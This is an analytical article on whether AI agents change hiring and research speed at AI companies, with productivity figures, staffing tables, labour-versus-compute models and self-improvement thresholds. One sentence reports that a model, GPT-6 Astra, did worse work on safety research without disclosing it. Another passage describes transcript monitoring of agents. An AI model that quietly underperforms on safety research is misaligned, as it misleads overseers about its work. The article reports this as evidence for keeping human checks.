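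Employees also spend effort deciding what to look at. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help just as urgently when they want a juice box opened as when they are bleeding. Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as writing plans for groups of agents, building dashboards to monitor them, or setting up one agent to sort the others' requests. Meta-work rose from 10 percent of their Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring, and its share was highest in infrastructure teams, at 29 percent. The number of reusable written instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

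Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, describes the 22 percent as a share of employees' time. But the figure comes from an automatic classifier that sorted 2,000 one-line summaries of Claude chats, so it leaves out whatever employees did away from Claude, including meetings. The median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

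Managing agents creates new work for people, including writing instructions for the agents. If an engineer spends ten hours on instructions that save 50 colleagues 15 minutes a week each, the company gets the time back within a week. Some of the new work should therefore shrink as the instructions improve, unless people use the time they save to start more agents, as they seem to have done so far.

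### Did agents make the engineers more productive?

Output per person rose in every job the study measured. Dominguez reports that commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level, database queries per data scientist and contracts per legal employee 3.1 times, deals per salesperson 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter 1.4 times.

Anthropic's sales were growing very fast, which could raise several of these numbers even if agents had no effect. Salespeople, for example, close more deals when demand for the product is already high. Wilmers and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, as Chen and Stratton did in their study of firms, to compare 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Adopters' code output rose sharply after adoption.

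This is good evidence that agents helped, but it is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial because, in the study's words, "tool adoption is not random". An engineer may adopt agents because they are starting a large new project, just as a firm may adopt them because it has a lot of software to build. The extra code would then be wrongly attributed to the agents.

The 74 engineers without agents are also unusual at Anthropic. They may have kept their old tools because agents helped little with their kind of work. They also worked alongside the adopters and may have had to review some of the extra code, which would have left them less time to write their own and made the adopters look better by comparison.

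A separate test checked whether agents write worse code by comparing code that agents and people had written for the same person, in the same month and in the same part of the program. Engineers deleted or reversed both at about the same rate within 90 days. This is reassuring, especially since the engineers couldn't have read all the code, but they may have given agents the easier pieces.

Dominguez trusts the commit figure least of all the numbers in the study, with good reason. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, commits rose by 20 percent after agents arrived, but finished work barely changed. Anthropic's increase is so much larger that some of the extra code probably reached its products. But Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code isn't necessarily better code or better business, and they didn't measure how much research Anthropic finished.

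### The critics

Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the study read like the work of "a company that wants to sell shares" and pointed out that no independent auditor had checked it. Ten days after publishing the study, the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November. Axios had remarked in January that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary.

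A motive like this is more likely to affect which figures a company publishes than whether they are true. Investors would welcome a fivefold rise in commits, but they might be less pleased to hear that agents spend most of a session waiting, or that the company has no plan for the juniors it isn't hiring. Still, Anthropic released only charts and totals, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis or try a different definition of "junior".

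Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to hand work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Baker criticized the policy but accepted that the change is real.

Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University suspects that some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Frank was talking about the wider job market, where conditions in jobs exposed to AI had begun to worsen before ChatGPT appeared. The explanation fits Anthropic poorly, because the company was not cutting staff.

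### How many people would Anthropic have hired without agents?

None of this shows whether Anthropic employs more or fewer people because of its agents. We would need to know how fast it would have grown without them, and its revenue was growing very fast. aiscroll's *OpenAI Doubles Down* put that revenue at $19 billion a year in spring 2026, ten times what it was a year earlier.

The next table describes a company whose revenue grows tenfold while its staff grows from 1,000 to 3,000. Each row assumes a different number of people the company would have needed without agents.

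| Staff growth without agents | Staff without agents | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10,000 | 7,000 fewer jobs |
| 5 times | 5,000 | 2,000 fewer jobs |
| 3 times | 3,000 | None |
| 2 times | 2,000 | 1,000 more jobs |

Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic earns two to four times as much per employee as Google did in 2003 or Meta in 2009, when those companies were also about five years old. At Google's or Meta's revenue per employee, Anthropic would need two to four times as many people to earn the same revenue, which points to the upper rows. But Epoch AI notes that revenue per employee varies a great deal between industries, and Anthropic has to spend a far larger share of its revenue on computing power than the young Google or Meta did. Its high revenue per employee may therefore be due more to the kind of business it is than to how much work its agents do.

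Coding agents are one of Anthropic's main products, so an Anthropic without them would have had much less revenue and far fewer employees. The more useful comparison is with a hypothetical Anthropic that sells agents but doesn't let its own staff use them. That company would need more people for each project, but it might also improve its models more slowly, lose customers to OpenAI and end up smaller than the real one.

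Anthropic could have afforded to hire more people. It had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It may have lacked suitable candidates or the time to train them, or it may not have needed more people.

The cost of computing power may also make a company choosier about whom it hires. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. With about 3,500 employees, that is nearly $3 million per person in three months, or more than $11 million a year. An employee whose judgement made their share of the computing power 5 percent more productive would add over half a million dollars a year in value, and one who wasted 5 percent would cost the company as much. The figure for research is lower because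 much of this computing power serves customers. Even so, spending on this scale could lead a company to pay a great deal for an experienced researcher and hesitate to hire a cheap beginner.

A clearer test will come when revenue growth slows. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's growth already slowed in the third quarter of 2026, though probably only temporarily. Epoch AI calls it a natural starting assumption that the leading companies' growth will fall from tripling each year to doubling, and later to 50 percent or less, but asks how far the rapid growth in 2026 should change that view. If agents halved the labour needed for each piece of work and the amount of work grew by only 50 percent, a company would need a quarter fewer people.

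### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

Leading AI companies were growing quickly long before agents could do much of their coding. The Information reported the early figures in this table.

| Company | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | Over 3,500 (October) |
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 8,000 (planned for year end) |

Anthropic's staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2023. If it tripled in the latest year, it had only doubled each year before that, so hiring sped up as agents took over the coding. This shows that a company doesn't have to shrink, or even grow more slowly, once it no longer needs people to write code. Revenue was also growing tenfold, which could explain the hiring, so little else can be ruled out.

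*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that headcount grew 2.4-fold a year at Anthropic and 2-fold at OpenAI, but only 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. The employee counts behind such estimates are poor. Since the end of 2023, market research firms have reported about twice as many OpenAI employees as news organisations have. Counts based on news reports imply that OpenAI grew 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic threefold.

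The figure for Google DeepMind may better reflect growth in research staff. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees work in support roles, while people who do the same jobs for Google may not count as DeepMind staff. If research teams at the other companies also grew by about 40 percent a year, most of the new jobs there went to people who sell, deploy or support AI. But DeepMind is older and larger than its rivals, so it would probably grow more slowly anyway.

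Recent job advertisements show the same emphasis. Epoch AI found that openings at AI companies had risen most in technical roles that help customers use AI. People in these roles would count as technical staff in a breakdown like Anthropic's, although they may never run an experiment. OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 employees probably includes many of them. The aiscroll article describes the plan alongside a fall in OpenAI's share of business spending on AI from 50 to 27 percent. To win back customers, OpenAI would need salespeople and engineers who can work with them.

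Some companies have cut jobs in AI, for reasons that had little to do with coding agents. Meta recruited researchers at enormous salaries in the summer of 2025, then cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October, including some in its older research laboratory. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. Brooks made a similar argument about software teams. The new group working on Meta's most advanced models kept its staff and went on hiring. In September 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 people who labelled training data. Few of those workers were probably researchers or software engineers, and the company said it would recruit more specialists for similar work.

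New companies may show the effect of agents more clearly, because they can choose their size from the start. Rembrand Koning and Hyunjin Kim, whose work Dominguez cites, found that start-ups built around AI were 25 percent smaller than others and employed a larger share of senior people. Older companies have to rearrange existing jobs first, and people at the 58 companies in Anthropic's interviews often found AI most valuable when they had rearranged them. Smaller start-ups don't necessarily mean fewer jobs overall, because agents may also make it possible to start more companies.

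These companies can hire rapidly without expecting to need so many people for long. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic plans to "close the loop", so that its AI improves itself, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Zhou describes a survey of 1,334 Anthropic employees in which more than half expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their work by 2030, and the average answer was 75 percent. If AI did three-quarters of the work, the company would have to take on four times as much work to keep all its employees busy.

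## Which parts of AI research still need people

Some Anthropic employees guess that AI will do three-quarters of their work by 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to measure how much of their research AI does now.

### The tasks researchers hand to agents

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human intervention. The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

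The delegated tasks aren't a random sample of research because researchers chose them, and the mix changed between March and October. Suppose agents succeed at 70 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If the easy share of delegated tasks rose from 22 to 60 percent, the success rate would double from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. But people may also delegate harder tasks as they come to trust agents, in which case the success rate would understate how much the agents improved.

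In the charts OpenAI published in September, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks counted as successful had needed human intervention, as The Rundown AI pointed out. The charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks in writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. So agents can take over some non-coding work, such as monitoring, before they can do all the coding, and some of the hardest engineering still needs people.

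To see what these rates mean for labour, suppose a task takes three hours by hand. A researcher spends 15 minutes explaining it to an agent and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails.

| Kind of task | Agent succeeds | Human hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours, March | 23% | 2.6 |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 1.9 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 0.9 |
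| Code that serves models | 25% | 2.5 |

At October's rate, delegating saves 38 percent of the researcher's time. The saving depends on how quickly people can tell a good result from a bad one. If explaining and checking took researchers more than about 83 minutes, delegating would take up more of their time than it saved.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. If the team would lose those people for the same three months, six people with agents would be about as good as ten without them, which would make each person with agents about 1.7 times as productive. These answers are only opinions, and developers in METR's first trial badly overestimated how much AI helped them. Teams can also manage without colleagues more easily for three months than permanently.

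### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of all the company's AI research and development that AI performs, including work that nobody would hand over completely. It also proposes measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

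"Led" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude works out why a data pipeline is broken, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude did none of the measured work at level 5, which involves no people, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work.

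IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. Separate Claude models then rated the level of automation. The 26% figure gives more weight to tasks that take up more of people's working time.

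Using Claude as the rater makes it possible to cover thousands of tasks, but it is also a weakness. If a person corrects an agent in a conversation that leaves no record, the raters would give Claude too much credit. Separate copies of Claude could also make the same mistakes as each other.

The rise from under 1 to 26 percent may exaggerate the change in human labour, because only tasks at level 4 or above count. Suppose a quarter of the work needed a person 30 percent of the time in February and 20 percent in August, and raters counted work as led by AI if it needed a person less than 25 percent of the time. The share led by AI would rise from zero to a quarter, but total human labour would fall by only 2.5 percent of what the work would need without AI. The real fall was probably larger, but the 26 percent figure doesn't show how large.

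A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a more basic objection to measuring AI's share of the work, because AI changes which work a company does. If agents lead a thousand small clean-up jobs that nobody would otherwise have started, AI's share rises but people are just as busy as before.

### Why code overstates research progress

Coding is far more automated than the rest of AI research. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 share-sale filing that Claude accounted for over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. A month earlier, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work. Anthropic says the share of code depends on which code one counts. Its May figure of more than 80 percent covered code that went into its products and systems, while its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more also included scripts and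 experimental code.

Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. For example, a researcher testing whether a model learns better from easy problems first might write 200 lines of code by hand. An agent might write 1,600 lines for the same experiment, including a dashboard, a dozen extra tests and several variations on the sorting method, but the researcher would still get only one answer.

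Some of the extra code that AI writes is useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic didn't save four years of labour. Redwood Research guessed that an engineer's productivity might not double when AI writes 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

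In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the research itself. The rough doubling METR found was a 1.9-fold increase in how fast Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speedup to AI assistance.

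An eightfold increase in code came before a rough doubling in the pace of progress. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since research also needs chips and good ideas, and Anthropic was hiring quickly. Still, lines of code would be a very poor predictor of staffing or the pace of progress.

A doubling could still mean that researchers are working several times as fast. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research is sceptical of the employees' estimate, but also guesses that AI progress would double only if people worked about five times as fast. If that guess and METR's estimate are both right, the employees may have been more accurate than Redwood thought, at least by October.

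### How good is AI's research judgement?

Claude needs little help once someone has set a goal and a way to score the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

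The April 2026 project in which agents designed every experiment studied how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Nobody could have learned that from the score, so a researcher has to know when a high score on a small problem will hold on a large one.

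Anthropic has tested one kind of judgement, choosing what to do next, using real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. In each session, a researcher was working on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction and later corrected course. It showed Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

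Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance could move either figure by 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice and many sensible alternatives would have been better. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. If those rates held generally, researchers would have to go wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions for Claude's suggestions to be better than theirs at least half the time.

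The lower score is also evidence that the judge didn't automatically favor suggestions from another Claude, though a weaker bias is still possible. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known outcome of the researcher's choice with a predicted outcome for the model's.

A model whose judgement is usually worse than a researcher's can still help if the researcher recognises its good suggestions. At this stage, AI makes the researcher more valuable, because someone has to choose between the ideas. If researchers learned that the model's suggestions were nearly always better than their own, they would have less reason to check them.

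The test also covers only the next step within an investigation. Nobody has published a similar test of choosing which investigation to start. Such a test would be much harder to run because a company that spends six months on one approach rarely finds out what the others would have produced.

In interviews reported by The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers still criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These researchers know the work first-hand, but an idea often has several sources, and they may not remember who suggested what.

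*Our latest work*, from the independent research group Epoch AI, describes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which have the highest scores on the group's combined index of AI benchmarks. High benchmark scores therefore don't yet mean that a model can replace a researcher, even one outside the AI companies.

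### Checking the agents' work

People could still be needed to check results even if agents chose good experiments. OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics in October 2026. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised another fourteen. The Rundown AI suggests that AI research could face a similar burden of checking as agents produce more candidate improvements. A mathematical proof is also easier to check than a claim that a new training method will work on a larger model.

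OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, which is a strong reason to keep people checking.

But checking may not employ many people. At Anthropic, according to IT之家, an automated system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and only about 50 of the most serious go to a human reviewer. This shows that a company can limit human review to a small number of cases by having AI select them. However, this monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour and doesn't replace the engineers and researchers who judge whether an experiment is sound.

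AI also checks code. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. People had missed all of those bugs. A company has a reason to use both human and AI reviewers as long as they miss different mistakes.

### Will judgement stay scarce?

Anthropic offers two interpretations of its evidence. In the cautious one, Claude never develops good research taste, so human judgement stays scarce and becomes more valuable, as the theory of remaining tasks predicts. In the bolder one, AI eventually acquires taste too, just as it learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. In that case, researchers would become more valuable after agents took over the coding, but only until agents could handle the judgement as well.

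Anthropic accepts that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more computing power and data. Training AI to have that judgement could be difficult because the feedback is slow. A coding agent can run a test within seconds, but a researcher may spend a year on a direction and still not know whether it was worth the time.

But research may need less of this judgement than researchers tend to think. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If so, agents with only moderate judgement could do most of the work, and could make up for some bad choices by running more experiments, provided they had enough chips to run them.

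The speed of recent change suggests that people's advantage will be brief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away. Another naive extrapolation gives a later date. If the share of work Claude leads kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would reach 100 percent in early 2028, close to OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. A person would still supervise each task, because leading a task isn't the same as fully automating it. Either trend could change pace, and the last tasks left to people are likely to be the hardest to automate.

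Better measurements could help, but they are difficult to get. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast the automation of AI research and comes almost entirely from patchy information that companies choose to release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

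Agents will probably take over small decisions first, since they already make many of them and companies can compare the results. People may keep making the larger choices for longer, such as which approach should get a month on the company's chips, but there are far fewer of those. If agents handled everything except the large choices in the laboratory with 100 researchers and 20 projects a year, one person might direct five projects, so four people could direct the original 20. To keep all 100 researchers busy, the laboratory would have to run 500 projects a year, 25 times as many as before, and find the chips for them.

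People could also keep some tasks after AI is able to do them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call research automatable when AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. They note that companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. The cost of agents could also be a reason to keep people. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less than that, but replacing people with agents that need that much computing power would still cost money.

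Companies have to decide whom to hire before they know how long judgement will stay scarce. Suppose a new researcher takes a year to become useful. The company gets nine useful years if the job lasts ten years, but only one if agents can do the job after two. A company that thinks agents will likely take over that soon has good reason to hire people who already have judgement rather than train beginners, even while it has more research than its staff can handle.

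## Models of AI research with people, AI and computing power

A new researcher at an AI company needs computing power to test ideas. If projects are already waiting for it, another person's ideas may only make the wait longer. A small model shows how this shortage affects the speed of research and the number of people a company wants.

### When AI helps researchers

Suppose research comes from two equally important inputs, labour and experiment compute. Both start at 1, and so does the amount of research. Economists often combine inputs with this formula:

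research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here the elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily labour can replace compute, whereas in the earlier formulas for employment it measured how easily AI could replace people. When σ is high, extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. For example, people may have time to check a program for bugs before running it, or to find a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

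AI then makes each person ten times as productive, while the number of chips stays the same. Labour rises to 10 and compute remains at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so

research = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 10 + ½ ÷ 1) = 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.82

With compute fixed, ten times as much labour produces only 1.8 times as much research. Even unlimited labour could only double the original amount, because the compute term of ½ would remain.

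If the laboratory with 100 researchers hires one more, labour rises by 1 percent. Before AI, this would have raised research from 1 to 1.0050. With AI, it raises labour from 10 to 10.1 and research from 1.8182 to 1.8198. The new researcher adds 0.0016 instead of 0.0050, about a third as much, despite working ten times as fast.

If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of labour × compute, and research rises to √10, or about 3.2. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and research rises to (½ × √10 + ½)², or about 4.3. Repeating the calculation with one more researcher gives the remaining values in the table.

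| σ between labour and compute | Research with AI | What one more researcher adds, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 0.33 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 6.6 times |

The two columns rise together because making 100 people ten times as productive has the same effect in this model as hiring another 900. If that much extra labour is useful, one more person is useful too. If everyone is waiting for chips, neither helps much. So anyone who expects coding agents to speed up research enormously while people still direct it should also expect AI companies to want more researchers. With a tenfold gain in productivity, one more researcher adds more than before if σ is above about 0.65.

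Suppose salaries and the value of each unit of research stay the same, and the laboratory hires or cuts staff until the last researcher adds as much research as the last one did before AI. At a σ of 0.5, the laboratory shrinks from 100 people to 53. At a σ of 1, it grows to 1,000. At a σ of 2, it keeps hiring without limit, because every further researcher adds at least five times as much as the last one did before AI. A real company would stop when it ran out of money, good candidates or uses for the research.

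The model also leaves out growth in computing power. If computing power rises tenfold along with labour, research rises tenfold at any σ, and one more researcher adds ten times as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in about two years. A shortage of chips therefore needn't stop a company from hiring, as long as it keeps buying more.

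### When AI replaces researchers

Suppose that instead of making people faster, the laboratory runs 900 AI workers, each as good as a researcher at every part of the job. Labour again rises tenfold, so research is again multiplied by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3. But a new researcher now adds one person's work instead of ten, so hiring is worth a tenth of the figures in the table, or 0.03, 0.3 and 0.7 times what it was worth before AI.

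Even if labour and compute were perfectly interchangeable, one more researcher would add no more than before. At any σ in the table, a company that still had to pay the old salary would have no reason to keep any researchers. A large speedup therefore helps researchers' jobs only while AI research still depends on them.

Today's agents are somewhere in between. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which agents tried to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Interviews with people who had worked on the same problem suggested that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents found the first improvements for less, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, so people were still worth paying for the harder improvements. The result for agents comes from a single run, though, and a newer model might get further before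 it stalls.

AI workers also use chips that experiments could have used. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI workers took a fifth of the chips in the small model, research would rise to 1.5 times its original level instead of 1.8 times at a σ of 0.5. At a σ of 2, the proportional loss would be much smaller, with research rising to 4.1 times its original level instead of 4.3.

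### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 company-year observations from 2014 to 2024 and assumed that AI did none of the research labour in that period.

They estimate σ from how much more computing power companies use per employee when pay rises relative to its price. If relative pay doubles and companies use four times as much computing power per employee, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5. Computing power actually became far cheaper relative to pay, and companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes.

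But researchers may need larger experiments as the leading models grow, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. If a company's research compute and the compute needed to train its leading models both grow 100-fold, it can run no more of these experiments than before.

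Models grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute, whereas they would have shifted it towards staff if people had been a good substitute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that companies need people and large experiments in fixed proportions.

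The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used to train models. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The same training figures also enter both sides of the second calculation, so its close statistical fit is less impressive.

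The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that labour and compute are complements rather than substitutes. Their headcounts also include salespeople and other staff who do no research.

Better records of how companies divide their spending would help. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed they used a third as much. The error wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, because those estimates depend only on changes, but nobody has shown that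 the ratio was constant.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a weight of a third in the small model instead of a half, the tenfold gain in productivity multiplies research by only 1.4, 2.2 or 3.0. The weight may be lower still at a company that spends as much on chips as Anthropic does now.

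Researchers' guesses about how much compute affects their speed are inconsistent. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the study behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked a few AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median of six answers was 60 percent of their current speed, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for companies whose research needs more chips. In the small model with equal weights, 40 percent implies a σ of about 1.6. But in a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the typical answer was that ten times as much compute would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast, which fits a σ of about 0.5 or a small weight on compute.

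The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers might not reveal much about σ, because doubling the researchers in the small model raises research by 33 percent at a σ of 0.5 and by 46 percent at a σ of 2. Few managers could tell those two increases apart. Asking about a tenfold change would distinguish the values of σ much better, but managers have less experience with changes that large.

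### Ideas that get harder to find

A research team can slow down even if it has enough chips, because it usually finds the easiest improvements first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors had required ever more research effort.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which each researcher writes one paper a month. Doubling the efficiency of AI software takes two papers the first time, six the second and 18 the third. A researcher working alone would need two months, then six, then 18. To double efficiency every two months, a laboratory would need one researcher, then three, then nine.

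A company therefore has a reason to keep hiring as ideas get harder to find, even as its tools improve. If AI triples each researcher's output during each of those two-month periods, the company can keep up the pace with one person. If AI only doubles their output, the company needs 1.5 people for the second doubling and 2.25 for the third. Productivity and headcount then rise together while the pace of progress stays the same.

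Part of the rapid growth in research staff at AI companies may therefore have gone into holding the pace steady.

### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strongly AI would have to speed up research for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. Three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

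The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient for each 1 percent rise in research effort. An algorithm is more efficient if it takes less computing power to train an equally capable model. Research effort includes people and the computing power used to run experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year.

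They measure how good AI is with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, which makes the last quantity 6.5.

There is almost no direct evidence on the middle quantity, the rise in research effort from one more point on the index. So Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would need to be:

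1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.15, or 15 percent per point

If research effort rises by 1 percent, algorithms eventually become 1 percent more efficient than they would have been, which adds 0.065 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, that increase adds about another 1 percent to research effort, and the gain sustains itself. At 9 percent per point, the increase adds only about 0.6 percent, the next round adds about 0.3 percent, and each later round adds less.

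They roughly estimate that each additional point in a model's score has recently raised productivity by 9 percent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clearly measurable benefit for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's research staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A 9 percent gain repeated 16 times multiplies productivity by about four. By this estimate, AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, and keeping up the pace still depends partly on adding people and chips.

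Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also measures only the productivity of people, who are one part of research effort. In the small model, making people four times as productive doubles the amount of research at a σ of 1, or 4.4 percent more per index point. At a σ of 0.5, the increase is 3 percent per point. The survey asked about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points measure the distance to a different model.

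But an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect of each point has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

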